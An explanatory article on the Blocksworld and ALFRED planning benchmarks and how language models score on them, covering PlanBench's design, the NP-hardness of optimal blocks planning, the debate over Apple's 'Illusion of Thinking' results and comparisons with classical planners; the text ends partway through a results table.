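# Blocksworld and ALFRED: Testing Whether Language Models Can Plan and Act in Simulated Worlds

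## What are Blocksworld and ALFRED, and why give them to language models?

Blocksworld and ALFRED are two tests of planning, which means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. In Blocksworld, a program must rearrange stacks of blocks on a table into a required arrangement, moving one block at a time. In ALFRED, it must do a household chore in a simulated home, following instructions in English, such as putting a heated apple in the fridge. Researchers built both tests for other kinds of program, but since about 2022 they have also given several adapted versions to large language models. These are the systems behind chatbots, and they learn from very large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. Researchers use the results as evidence in a long-running debate over whether such models can plan.

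### Four blocks and an apple

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes a Blocksworld problem with four blocks. The red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the blue and orange blocks are on the table. A hand can hold one block at a time and can pick up only a block with nothing on top of it. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. This problem is enough to introduce the basic vocabulary of planning.

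The *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment: which block is on what, which blocks are clear (have nothing on top), and whether the hand is empty. An *action* turns one state into another. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must be true for the action to be possible, and its *effects* are the facts it makes true or false. Putting down a block has one precondition, that the hand is holding it. The effects are that the block is on the table and clear, and that the hand is empty. The *goal* is a list of facts that must be true at the end. Here the only goal is that orange is on red, which doesn't specify where yellow and blue end up.

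A *plan* is a sequence of actions. It is a *valid plan* if every action is possible when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. The obvious two-step plan, pick up orange and stack it on red, is invalid because yellow is on top of orange, so orange cannot be picked up. Four steps work: unstack yellow from orange, put yellow down, pick up orange, stack orange on red. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, gave six steps. After putting yellow down, it also took red off blue and set red on the table before moving orange. The two extra steps were unnecessary, but every step was possible and orange ended up on red, so Valmeekam and colleagues counted the answer as a success. GPT-4's plan was valid but not an *optimal plan*, which is a valid plan that no other valid plan beats on length or cost. The four-step plan is optimal because lifting yellow off orange and letting it go takes two actions,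 and moving orange takes two more.

In symbols, a state $s$ is a set of facts, and an action $a$ has three sets of facts attached to it: its preconditions $\text{pre}(a)$, the facts it adds, $\text{add}(a)$, and the facts it deletes, $\text{del}(a)$. The action is possible in $s$ if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it produces the new state

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

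A plan $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that passes through states $s_0, \dots, s_n$ is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state before it, $\text{pre}(a_i) \subseteq s_{i-1}$, and the goal holds in the final state, $G \subseteq s_n$. A short program can check this in one pass through the plan.

The household task can be described in the same terms, though its world is messier. For "put a heated apple in the fridge", the state includes where the apples are, which of them are hot and whether the fridge door is open. A sensible plan is to find an apple, pick it up, heat it in the microwave, carry it to the fridge and put it in. Most of the preconditions are common sense (for example, the fridge must be open before anything can go into it). The same apple must be both hot and in the fridge, so a hot potato in the fridge next to a cold apple does not meet the goal.

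The big difference from the blocks problem is that the agent, the program that chooses the actions, does not know the whole state at the start. In a sample run of this task in *StateAct* (2024), a paper on prompting language models to act, the agent goes to the fridge first to look for an apple, finds the door closed and has to open it. The blocks problem requires no search because the problem statement contains every relevant fact.

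### Where the two tasks came from

Blocksworld grew out of work with real blocks. MIT Technology Review's *The tricky challenge of making machines that see* (1968), by the MIT researcher Marvin Minsky, describes a computer with a television camera and a mechanical arm that could recognise blocks, sort them by size or pile them into as high a tower as possible. MIT CSAIL's archive film *Various MIT AI Lab Research* shows a robot arm moving toy blocks, then Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, whose blocks existed only inside the computer. Winograd's blocks varied in size and colour and included pyramids. Planning researchers later reduced this to identical cubes on a large table, a version that Gupta and Nau (1992) defined formally in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, admit that this version has little practical use, but say it has been by far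 the most common example in the planning literature since the 1960s. They defend it as a source of clear problems on which researchers can both prove theorems and run systematic experiments.

From 1998 the field also held competitions for classical planners, which are search programs that find a plan from a formal description of the actions, the start state and the goal. Bacchus (2000), who organised the second competition, reports in *The Role of Logic in Planning* that the start state was always fixed and fully known, and that every problem was written in the same notation, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). One entrant, TALPlanner, had hand-written advice about blocks and solved 500-block problems in little more than a second. The WITAS Project's *TALPlanner Wins First Prize at AIPS Planning Competition* reports that someone at the conference said Blocksworld was now of no interest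 even as a benchmark. That was a bit hasty, since the best planner without such advice needed about 1,000 seconds for 50 blocks. Still, by 2000 nobody doubted that software could solve Blocksworld, and the question became open again only for language models.

ALFRED came from research on robots that follow language. In *ALFRED*, Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) observed that a robot among people has to connect what they say to the things around it. Most earlier work had connected words to still pictures, or had trained agents to follow a written route through a building where nothing moved. Roboticists had built machines that took instructions for cooking or clearing a table, but usually in a few rooms with a few objects. ALFRED set chores in 120 simulated kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms, where actions change things and some changes, such as slicing an apple, are permanent.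 The agent sees only a first-person view. ALFRED is closer to Blocksworld than it looks, because Shridhar, Han and colleagues wrote the rules of the household in PDDL and used a classical planner to produce the example solutions.

### Why language models

Before 2022, researchers who used ALFRED trained their programs on it. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) suspected that a model trained on a lot of ordinary text might have already learned how to do household chores. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, they tested this without further training. They showed OpenAI's models GPT-3 and Codex one example chore with its list of steps, followed by the name of a new chore such as "make breakfast", and let the model continue. Only the larger models wrote plausible lists.

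The plans looked plausible, but only 18% could run in VirtualHome, a simulated home. The rest named actions or objects that the simulator lacked, or left out necessary steps such as opening the fridge. Huang and colleagues then replaced each step, as the model wrote it, with the nearest permitted action, and picked a worked example closer to the task. This raised the share of plans that could run to 79%, but human judges found the plans somewhat less correct than before.

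Results like this contributed to a wider claim that language models, once large enough, develop abilities nobody trained them for, including planning. In response, Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench to evaluate these emerging planning abilities, "if any". They objected that most of the evidence came from everyday chores, where one cannot tell whether a model is planning or repeating text from its training data. A model trained on thousands of recipes can list the steps of making breakfast without working anything out. It has much less relevant text to draw on when it must get an orange block onto a red one from an arbitrary starting position, under rules set out in the question.

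The other attraction was that a program could check the results. Huang and colleagues had to pay people to judge whether a plan for "make breakfast" really amounted to making breakfast. For a blocks problem, the one-pass check is enough, and for a household task the simulator records whether the apple is hot and where it is. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, add that formal planning problems range from trivial to extremely hard. Researchers can also generate new ones at will, which lowers the risk that the test problems were in a model's training data.

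### Planning in advance and acting step by step

Huang and colleagues judged complete plans, written before anything had happened in the simulated home. Most Blocksworld tests work the same way. This suits Blocksworld because the start state is known and every action has exactly the effects described, so the model would learn nothing new by acting. But one impossible step makes the whole plan invalid.

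A model that plans a household task in advance has to guess where objects such as apples are. It can instead choose each action after reading the result of the last one. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a language model to work this way and to write short notes to itself between actions, such as "now I need to heat it". They tested the method on ALFWorld, a version of ALFRED's tasks in which the agent reads text and types commands. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, the method's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of agents trained on thousands of tasks.

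Much of the later work falls between the two. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the model issue several actions at a time and replan from the latest state when one fails. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a complete plan at every turn, but the simulator carries out only the first action. In its example, the model is told to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. The first plan takes the mug to the coffee machine. When the camera shows that the mug is dirty, the model changes the plan to wash it in the sink first. The sink turns out to be full, so the model changes the plan again to clear out a wine bottle and a potato.

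When a model acts step by step, the simulator's feedback helps it succeed, which makes its score harder to interpret. If the simulator reports that the fridge is closed, the model need not have remembered that fridges have doors. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that ReAct's success on ALFWorld depends partly on a world where an agent can usually recover from a wrong move. They say it also depends on prompts that treat the parts of a task separately and so largely ignore how one part can spoil another. They are probably right that such a score is weak evidence of planning in the Blocksworld sense. But a household robot would get feedback too, and changing a plan sensibly when the mug turns out to be dirty is a skill worth testing in its own right.

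### Text worlds, image worlds and the word "embodied"

The same apple task exists in several forms. In the original ALFRED, the agent receives camera images, moves and turns in small steps, and has to mark the pixels of the object it wants to pick up. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, built a text version of these rooms, where the agent reads that it is in the middle of a room and which pieces of furniture are around it. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives such an agent ten kinds of command, and a single command, such as "heat apple 1 with microwave 1", stands for a series of physical movements. In EB-ALFRED, the household part of EmbodiedBench, the agent gets images but acts through broad commands such as "find an apple". *RoboAgent* (2026) points out that commands like this can take the agent to any object in the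 room, whereas in ALFWorld the agent can go only to large fixed furniture and has to search for the apple.

In 2020, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues trained an agent much smaller than today's language models. In unfamiliar rooms, it completed 35% of tasks in the text world and 10% in the image world. For large language models, images can matter very little. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on 56.3% of EB-ALFRED tasks with images and 58.0% without them. The simulator's written replies, which often explain why an action failed, were apparently enough. In AsgardBench, which withholds such explanations, images more than doubled the success rates of all but the weakest models. So a model's score on an image-based test may depend very little on its ability to interpret images.

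Papers in this area call all these tests "embodied". *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of planning benchmarks, groups Blocksworld, ALFRED and ALFWorld under "embodied environments". The word comes from researchers who worked with robots because they held that intelligence needs a body in a real, noisy world. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) describes how the field has since moved largely into simulators. In the tests discussed here, "embodied" nearly always refers to a simulated body, often one that is only described in text. An ALFRED agent picks up an apple by issuing a Pickup command, which works if the agent is looking at the apple from close enough, and the agent has no simulated fingers that could drop it. In ALFWorld the body is a line of text about where the agent is standing, and in Blocksworld it is the phrase "the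 hand is empty".

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes what all this shows about planning as "a subject of intense debate". Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan or check plans on their own, and are useful mainly for proposing plans that other software then checks. Corrêa and colleagues hold that the newest models can plan. They tested them on new competition-style problems, and the best model solved more than the strongest classical planner. The two groups tested different generations of model, which explains part of the disagreement.

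## How is a Blocksworld test built, and what makes one hard?

Both sides of that debate use Blocksworld problems with the same four actions, but PlanBench's have at most five blocks, while the largest that Corrêa and colleagues gave to newer models has 477. A problem's difficulty also depends on whether the plan must be the shortest possible. A short program can find a valid plan for any number of blocks, but finding the shortest plan can be tricky with only 13.

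### The four actions

The hand can pick up a block from the table, put down the block it is holding, stack that block on another one, or unstack a block from the one beneath it. These are the rules that Valmeekam and colleagues use in PlanBench:

| Action | Preconditions | Facts that become true | Facts that become false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | the hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty |
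| Put down x | the hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | the hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, y is clear |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty |

The table has room for every block, so the hand can always put down whatever it is holding. In PDDL, the rule for picking up a block looks like this:

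```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (and (clear ?ob) (ontable ?ob) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?ob)
               (not (clear ?ob))
               (not (ontable ?ob))
               (not (handempty))))
```

The symbol `?ob` stands for any block, so one rule covers all of them. Each `not` marks a fact that the action deletes. A second file lists the blocks in one problem, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal.

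In PlanBench's orange-on-red problem, these rules mean yellow has to go on the table, because unstacking it fills the hand and the hand must be empty to pick up orange. GPT-4 also moved red to the table, which the rules allowed but the problem didn't require, since red was clear both before and after the move.

### Why any plan is easy and the shortest is not

GPT-4's plan matches the one a well-known method would produce, which is to put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This method solves every solvable problem. Gupta and Nau point out that solvability is quick to check. The goal must be physically possible (no two blocks directly on the same block, for example) and can mention only blocks that exist.

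The recipe also gives a limit on how long a plan needs to be. At least one of the $n$ blocks starts on the table, so the hand has to take down at most $n-1$ blocks. At least one block also ends on the table, so the hand has to stack at most $n-1$. Taking down or stacking a block takes two actions, so a plan needs at most $4(n-1)$ actions, or 16 for five blocks. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the longest optimal plan in PlanBench is also 16 actions. They read the reasoning of Google's Gemini models on much larger problems and found that the models often used this recipe rather than leaving useful parts of the towers standing.

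A program that searched blindly would have a much harder time, because the number of possible arrangements grows very fast. To count the ways of arranging $n$ blocks in $k$ towers, line the blocks up in any of $n!$ orders and cut the line at $k-1$ of its $n-1$ gaps. Then divide by $k!$, because it doesn't matter where on the table each tower stands. Adding up over every possible number of towers gives

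$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \binom{n-1}{k-1}\frac{n!}{k!}.$$

There are 13 possible arrangements of three blocks, 73 of four, 501 of five and about 59 million of ten. OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists the same numbers. For 477 blocks, the number has more than a thousand digits. The recipe avoids this problem because it never compares arrangements.

Gupta and Nau describe a better procedure, which moves a block straight to its final place whenever it can and otherwise puts a block on the table. It moves no block more than twice. Since every block out of place has to move at least once, the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux report that their programs for this kind of planning handle ten thousand blocks in a second. On average, the programs' plans are well under twice the shortest length.

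However, Gupta and Nau proved that guaranteeing the shortest plan is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that efficiently solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and such a method would also give efficient methods for a huge range of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing.

### Interfering goals and deadlocks

Planning researchers had mostly used Blocksworld to study goals that interfere with one another. The standard example is the *Sussman anomaly*, which Allen Brown proposed and the MIT researcher Gerald Sussman popularized. Blocks a and b start on the table, with c on top of a. The goal is to have a on b and b on c.

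Suppose a planner deals with "a on b" first. It puts c on the table and stacks a on b, which takes four steps. But it cannot move b while a is on top, so it has to take a off, stack b on c, and put a back, for a total of ten steps. If it starts with "b on c" instead, it reaches that goal in two steps, but b and c are then both on top of a, and it has to take them off again. If it keeps working on one goal at a time, it needs 14 steps. The shortest plan has six steps. It starts on "a on b" by putting c on the table, then switches to the other goal and stacks b on c, and finally stacks a on b.

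Gupta and Nau showed that the difficulty of Blocksworld comes from *deadlocks*, in which blocks cannot go to their final places because they are in each other's way. Suppose a is on c and b is on d, and the goal is a on d and b on c. Block a has to wait for b to leave d, and b has to wait for a to leave c, so one of them must go to the table first. A single block can also be in its own way. If a is on b and the goal is a on c on b, a has to move aside so that c can go between them. The Sussman anomaly has no deadlock, and Gupta and Nau's simple procedure solves it in six steps by putting c on the table, b on c, and a on b.

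Gupta and Nau's results give the exact length of the shortest plan. Counting each hand action as a step, it is

$$2\,(m - q + r),$$

where $m$ is the number of blocks, $q$ is the number that can stay where they are, and $r$ is the smallest number of extra moves needed to break the deadlocks. In the orange-on-red problem, red and blue can stay and there is no deadlock, so the length is $2(4-2+0)=4$. For the Sussman anomaly it is $2(3-0+0)=6$, and for the swap of a and b it is $2(4-2+1)=6$.

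Only $r$ is hard to work out. With one deadlock, it hardly matters which block goes to the table, but deadlocks can overlap, and then one choice may break several of them. Gupta and Nau give a 13-block example with six deadlocks. Putting block j on the table breaks three of them, more than any other choice, but every plan that does this needs at least 16 moves (32 steps), when 15 moves are enough. They proved that such choices are hard in general by showing that a known NP-hard puzzle can be rewritten as a Blocksworld problem. The puzzle is to remove as few links as possible from a network of one-way links so that no loops remain.

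NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and many problems are easier. In *Blocks World Revisited* (2001), Slaney and Thiébaux studied which problems are easy and which are hard. They also wrote a program that finds shortest plans, and reported that it copes "pretty well" with up to about 150 blocks.

Most tests of language models accept any valid plan, so the hardness result matters less for them than it may seem. A model can follow the recipe without clever search, but it has to track accurately which block is where and write every step correctly.

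### How PlanBench works

Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench largely from existing planning research tools. A generator creates random start states and goals in PDDL. The main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks each, and a smaller set has problems about moving packages by truck and plane.

A simple program for generating random problems can produce some arrangements of blocks more often than others. If it places three blocks one after another, choosing at random among the table and the clear blocks, all three end up on the table one time in six, even though this is only one of 13 possible arrangements. Slaney and Thiébaux wrote a program that makes every arrangement equally likely, so that researchers don't accidentally test planners mostly on one kind of problem.

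Next, a translator turns the PDDL into English. It fills in a template for each kind of fact and action, producing phrases such as "the red block is clear", and joins the results. Fast Downward, a classical planner, finds a plan for each problem. The model then receives the rules in English, one problem with its solution, and a new problem to solve. It must write each action on its own line and finish with an end marker. A program converts these lines back into PDDL and passes them to VAL, a validator that checks the plan.

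Valmeekam and colleagues mark an answer wrong if the program cannot read it. In an earlier form of the test, described in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), they left unreadable answers out of the evaluation. A model that often ignored the format would score differently under the two rules.

PlanBench has eight types of test, of which only two ask for an ordinary plan from scratch. Plan generation accepts any valid plan, while in cost-optimal planning each action takes one minute and the model has to minimise the total time. When asked to put the orange block on the red one, GPT-4 gave the same six-step plan on both tests and correctly added up the time to six minutes. The plan passed plan generation but failed cost-optimal planning, because the goal can be reached in four minutes.

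The other six test related skills. In plan verification, the model has to judge whether a plan works and, if it doesn't, name either the first impossible action and a missing precondition, or a goal the plan fails to reach. In plan execution, it has to give the state that results from a sequence of actions. In replanning, the block in the hand unexpectedly ends up on another block partway through a plan, and the model has to continue from the new state. In goal reformulation, the model sees a solved problem, then the same problem with its goal facts reordered or with some added or removed. In plan reuse, the model gets problems that need only the first part of a plan it has just seen. Plan generalisation has 500 separate problems, all solvable by repeating a pattern such as adding clear blocks to a stack.

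### How researchers disguise the problem

Valmeekam and colleagues also disguised the problems by renaming the actions and facts. In *Mystery Blocksworld*, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A clear block is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", a held block is in "pain", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block on top of another "craves" it. The orange-on-red problem becomes a request to make object c crave object a, and the answer is to feast d from c, succumb d, attack c and overcome c from a. A second version uses random strings of letters and digits instead of misleading words.

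A classical planner uses names only to tell things apart, so the disguised problem is identical to the original for it. A language model may be relying on text about blocks in its training data, and the disguise is meant to remove that help. PlanBench's comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the names, though, because the ordinary prompt explains the rules in everyday sentences, while the Mystery prompt lists every precondition and effect, action by action. Corrêa and colleagues gave models the PDDL files directly and changed only the names, which they replaced with random strings.

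*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* rewrites Blocksworld as a puzzle about a network, which disguises its structure as well as its words. The table is a "root node", each block is a node with an arrow to the block on top of it, and the hand is a "transfer node" with room for one block. The four actions become ways of detaching and attaching nodes. Nothing in the wording suggests towers, but the same plan still works.

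### Larger problems and tighter rules

Five-block problems do little to distinguish strong models, so Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new Blocksworld problems with 5 to 477 blocks, modeled on those in a 2023 planning competition. For the problems it solved, LAMA, a widely used classical planner, produced plans of up to 1,194 steps, though some may be longer than necessary. The models received a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other kinds of planning problem, but no Blocksworld example. Each model had one attempt per problem and could not use tools.

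To control difficulty, the team that made the network puzzle varied the height of the towers (up to 1,000 blocks), the number of towers, and the number of blocks mentioned in the goal. In most of their problems, no two goal blocks start in the same tower, which makes the length of the shortest plan easy to calculate. Every block on top of a goal block has to go to the table, which takes two steps, and then each goal block except the bottom one takes two steps to stack. In one problem with 50 blocks, the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the shortest plan has $2 \times 7 + 2 \times 3 + 2 = 22$ steps. The facts appear in scrambled order, so the model first has to work out how the blocks are stacked.

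This design makes the problems long without making them hard in Gupta and Nau's sense. If no goal block starts above another, there are no deadlocks, and the simple procedure finds the shortest plan. To find optimal plans, a model has to follow a long procedure accurately, but it doesn't have to solve the part that makes optimal planning NP-hard. The experiments also include a version with two goal blocks in each tower, where one can get in the way of another.

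*Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) makes the rules stricter instead. Its table has a fixed number of positions, between three and six in the tests, and each position holds one stack. This rules out the basic recipe, since 20 blocks can't be spread over six positions. Gupta and Nau had shown that a plan is still easy to find with at least three positions and blocks of equal size. The planner can pile everything into two temporary stacks and dig through them for each block it needs, but this can take many more moves.

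Jobs and colleagues wrote 50 problems with 3 to 20 blocks, ten in each of five categories:

- Basic problems, in which every block can go straight to its final place.
- Problems in which some blocks have to go somewhere else first.
- Problems with no solution, which the model has to recognise.
- Problems with blocks of different sizes, in which a block can go only on one at least as large.
- Problems in which the model can see the names of only the top two blocks in each stack.

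Size limits combined with limited table space can make even the shortest plan very long. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which Jobs and colleagues include, there are three positions and each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves needed, so ten discs take at least 1,023 moves.

Their test also lets the model act through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. The model can look up the rules, ask for the current state, check a plan and then move the blocks one action at a time. If an action breaks a rule, the simulator rejects it and returns an explanation in English. This makes the test closer to a household task than to PlanBench, where the model has to get the whole plan right without feedback.

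### What a validator can and cannot establish

A validator such as VAL goes through the plan once, checking each action's preconditions and then the goal. Any plan it accepts solves the problem as the PDDL describes it, even if the steps are unusual.

The checking tool that Jobs and colleagues give their models confirms only that each action is possible. A plan that moved one block to the table and stopped would pass, so the model has to check separately whether it has reached the goal.

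Even a full validator doesn't measure whether a plan is efficient. To measure that, researchers compare the plan's length with the length of the shortest plan, which they get from a planner or a formula. *Analysis of Optimality* reports the extra length as a percentage of the shortest plan's length, so GPT-4's six-step plan for a problem solvable in four would count as 50% too long.

The test rejects a plan with one wrong step in 1,000 just as it rejects complete nonsense. To look more closely at GPT-4's failures, Valmeekam and colleagues tested its plans again under looser rules. In one version, actions could make facts true but never false, so a block stayed clear even with another on top of it. In another, they ignored preconditions, so any action was possible at any time. A plan that passes only when preconditions are ignored would reach the goal, but it includes actions that the normal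 rules don't allow.

A validator also cannot show how a model arrived at its plan. A model could produce the same list of actions by following the recipe, searching carefully or remembering a solution from its training data, and VAL would accept it in each case.

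## How well do language models plan in Blocksworld?

On PlanBench's 600 small problems, the best score rose from about 7% for the first models tested to 98% for o1-preview in late 2024. A public argument followed about whether the models' reasoning collapses once a puzzle gets big enough. By 2026, the best language models could solve problems with far more blocks, and they solved more of them than leading classical planners, though they used vastly more computing power.

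### The early record, 2022 to 2024

Valmeekam and colleagues first gave the 600 problems to GPT-3, which solved six. InstructGPT-3, a version trained to follow instructions, solved 41. It solved none of the five-block problems, and none of its correct plans had more than eight steps.

To find out whether the problems were too hard, the researchers also gave 50 people one problem each, with the same rules and one worked example. Of the 50, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were the shortest possible, although participants weren't asked for the shortest plan. With only 50 people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%, but even 65% is far above what any model achieved at the time.

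GPT-4 did much better than its predecessors in 2023 but still failed about two problems in three. Of 600 problems, it solved 206 with a worked example in the prompt and 210 without one. When Valmeekam and colleagues asked it to write out the state before and after each action, it solved 214. When they wrote the rules and problems in PDDL instead of English, it solved only 75 with an example and 106 without. They also trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 other Blocksworld problems with their solutions, after which it solved 122.

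Many of GPT-4's plans were not near misses. Around 39% failed even under the looser checking rules, which ignore every precondition and never let an action make a fact false. Under these rules, a plan fails only if some fact in the goal never becomes true. For example, if the goal is orange on red, a failing plan never stacks orange on red.

The table gives the number of problems solved out of 600 by some of the models that Valmeekam and colleagues tested up to late 2024. A dash means they report no score.

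| Model | With one worked example | Without an example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | – |
| InstructGPT-3 | 41 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 210 |
| GPT-4o | 170 | 213 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 356 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 329 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 284 | 376 |
| o1-mini | – | 340 |
| o1-preview | – | 587 |

Before o1-preview, the best score was 62.6%, by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That model solved 92 fewer problems when the prompt included an example, which should have helped. Small changes to the prompt can change scores this much, which is a reason not to read much into a gap of a few points between two models.

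### o1-preview: small problems, larger ones and impossible ones

o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, was one of the first *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to produce a long chain of working before they answer. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it within a week of its release. It solved 587 of the 600 problems, or 97.8%, which was well above the human score. (Its score fell a long way when they disguised the words.) The smaller o1-mini solved 340.

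The same group then made 110 harder problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans have 20 to 40 steps. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, report that o1-preview solved only 23.6% of these, mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 steps.

Some drop in accuracy is inevitable, because a longer plan offers more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a plan of $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. Suppose that o1-preview's 97.8% came from plans of about eight steps. Then $p$ is about 0.997, and the model should get about 92% of 30-step plans right. It did far worse, so its steps must have become less reliable as the problems grew. Perhaps it had trouble keeping track of more blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues also noticed that the length of its hidden reasoning levelled off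 on harder problems, as if OpenAI had capped it, and suggested that such a cap might be lowering its scores.

They also tested whether o1-preview could recognise an impossible problem. They took 100 of the small problems and added a requirement to each goal so that no arrangement of blocks could meet it. o1-preview correctly said that 27 of these had no solution. For 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation, which they counted as wrong, and for the other 54 it wrote a complete plan that could not work. Earlier models had almost never called any problem impossible. o1-preview never wrongly called an ordinary solvable problem impossible, but it did so for 11.5% of solvable problems when the words were replaced with random strings.

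Valmeekam and colleagues paid $42.12 per 100 problems for o1-preview and $1.80 for GPT-4. o1-preview averaged about 40 seconds per problem, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that o1 was a huge improvement, but that anyone choosing a planning tool should also consider its cost and the lack of any guarantee that its plans are correct.

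### Apple's puzzle and the replies

The next widely discussed result came from *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing size: the Tower of Hanoi, a checkers puzzle, a river-crossing puzzle and a version of Blocksworld called Blocks World. They reported that every model's accuracy fell to near zero once a puzzle passed a certain size.

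Unlike PlanBench's, their Blocks World has only three positions for stacks. At the start, the blocks are split between two stacks and the third position is empty. The goal is a single stack on the first position in which blocks from the two original stacks alternate. With four blocks, the stacks start as A-B and C-D (bottom to top), and the goal is D-B-C-A. Each move takes the top block of one stack straight to another, so it corresponds to two hand actions in PlanBench.

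That leaves no room for the basic recipe, but a simple method still works. Seven moves solve the four-block puzzle: B goes onto D, A goes to the empty position, B goes onto A, then D, B, C and A go to the first position in that order. The same pattern works for any even number of blocks $N$ and takes $2N-1$ moves, or 59 moves for 30 blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length before answering, and the same companies' counterparts that don't. On Blocks World, the accuracy of both kinds had collapsed by 30 blocks. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded only 44% of the time with four blocks. The models also tended to write less reasoning once the puzzles were too hard for them, although they had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how these models'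 reasoning scales.

Two of the best-known objections to Shojaee and colleagues' study concern puzzles other than Blocksworld. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that some Tower of Hanoi solutions were so long that models cut them short on purpose. With 15 discs, the full solution has 32,767 moves. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, several models usually got it right, though he ran only a few trials. He also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three have no solution, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving them.

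Limits on answer length can't explain the models' poor Blocks World results. By Lawsen's own estimate of about ten tokens per move (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), a 59-move answer takes about 600 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. Unsolvable puzzles can't explain the results either, because all the Blocks World puzzles have solutions.

Lawsen's one objection to Blocks World is that the prompt he quotes asks for the *minimum* sequence of moves, while the checker accepted any valid one. A model following the instruction could search for the shortest plan, which is NP-hard in general. The objection is fair, but the wording probably explains only part of the failure, because three positions never allow more than six possible moves at each step and the puzzle follows the same pattern at every size. The prompt printed in the revised version of Apple's paper no longer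 includes the word "minimum", but it still gives the fewest moves as the objective. The paper's replies to critics don't cover this point. Without a comparison of the two wordings, it's hard to say how much the word mattered.

The revised paper does respond to the other criticisms. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river crossings and the longest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and noted that models usually made their first mistake long before reaching the output limit. They also tested whether randomness caused the failures. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so an unlucky choice becomes likely over a long answer. When DeepSeek-R1 was made to always choose the most likely token, it did worse on Blocks World, with its accuracy collapsing at four blocks instead of 30.

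Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their results partly support both sides. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and the model still struggled at around eight discs. But when they used only solvable river crossings, it solved ones with as many as 100 pairs. Neither they nor Lawsen reran Blocks World.

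### Language models against classical planners

The most thorough comparison so far is the revised 2026 version of the paper by Corrêa and colleagues. They tested models on eight sets of 45 problems, each set based on a different kind of task from the 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld. In all eight sets, the models had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a problem counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan.

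They gave the same problems to three classical planners: LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. The last two each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The table shows how many of the 45 problems of each kind the planners and two of the models solved.

| Kind of task | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
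| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
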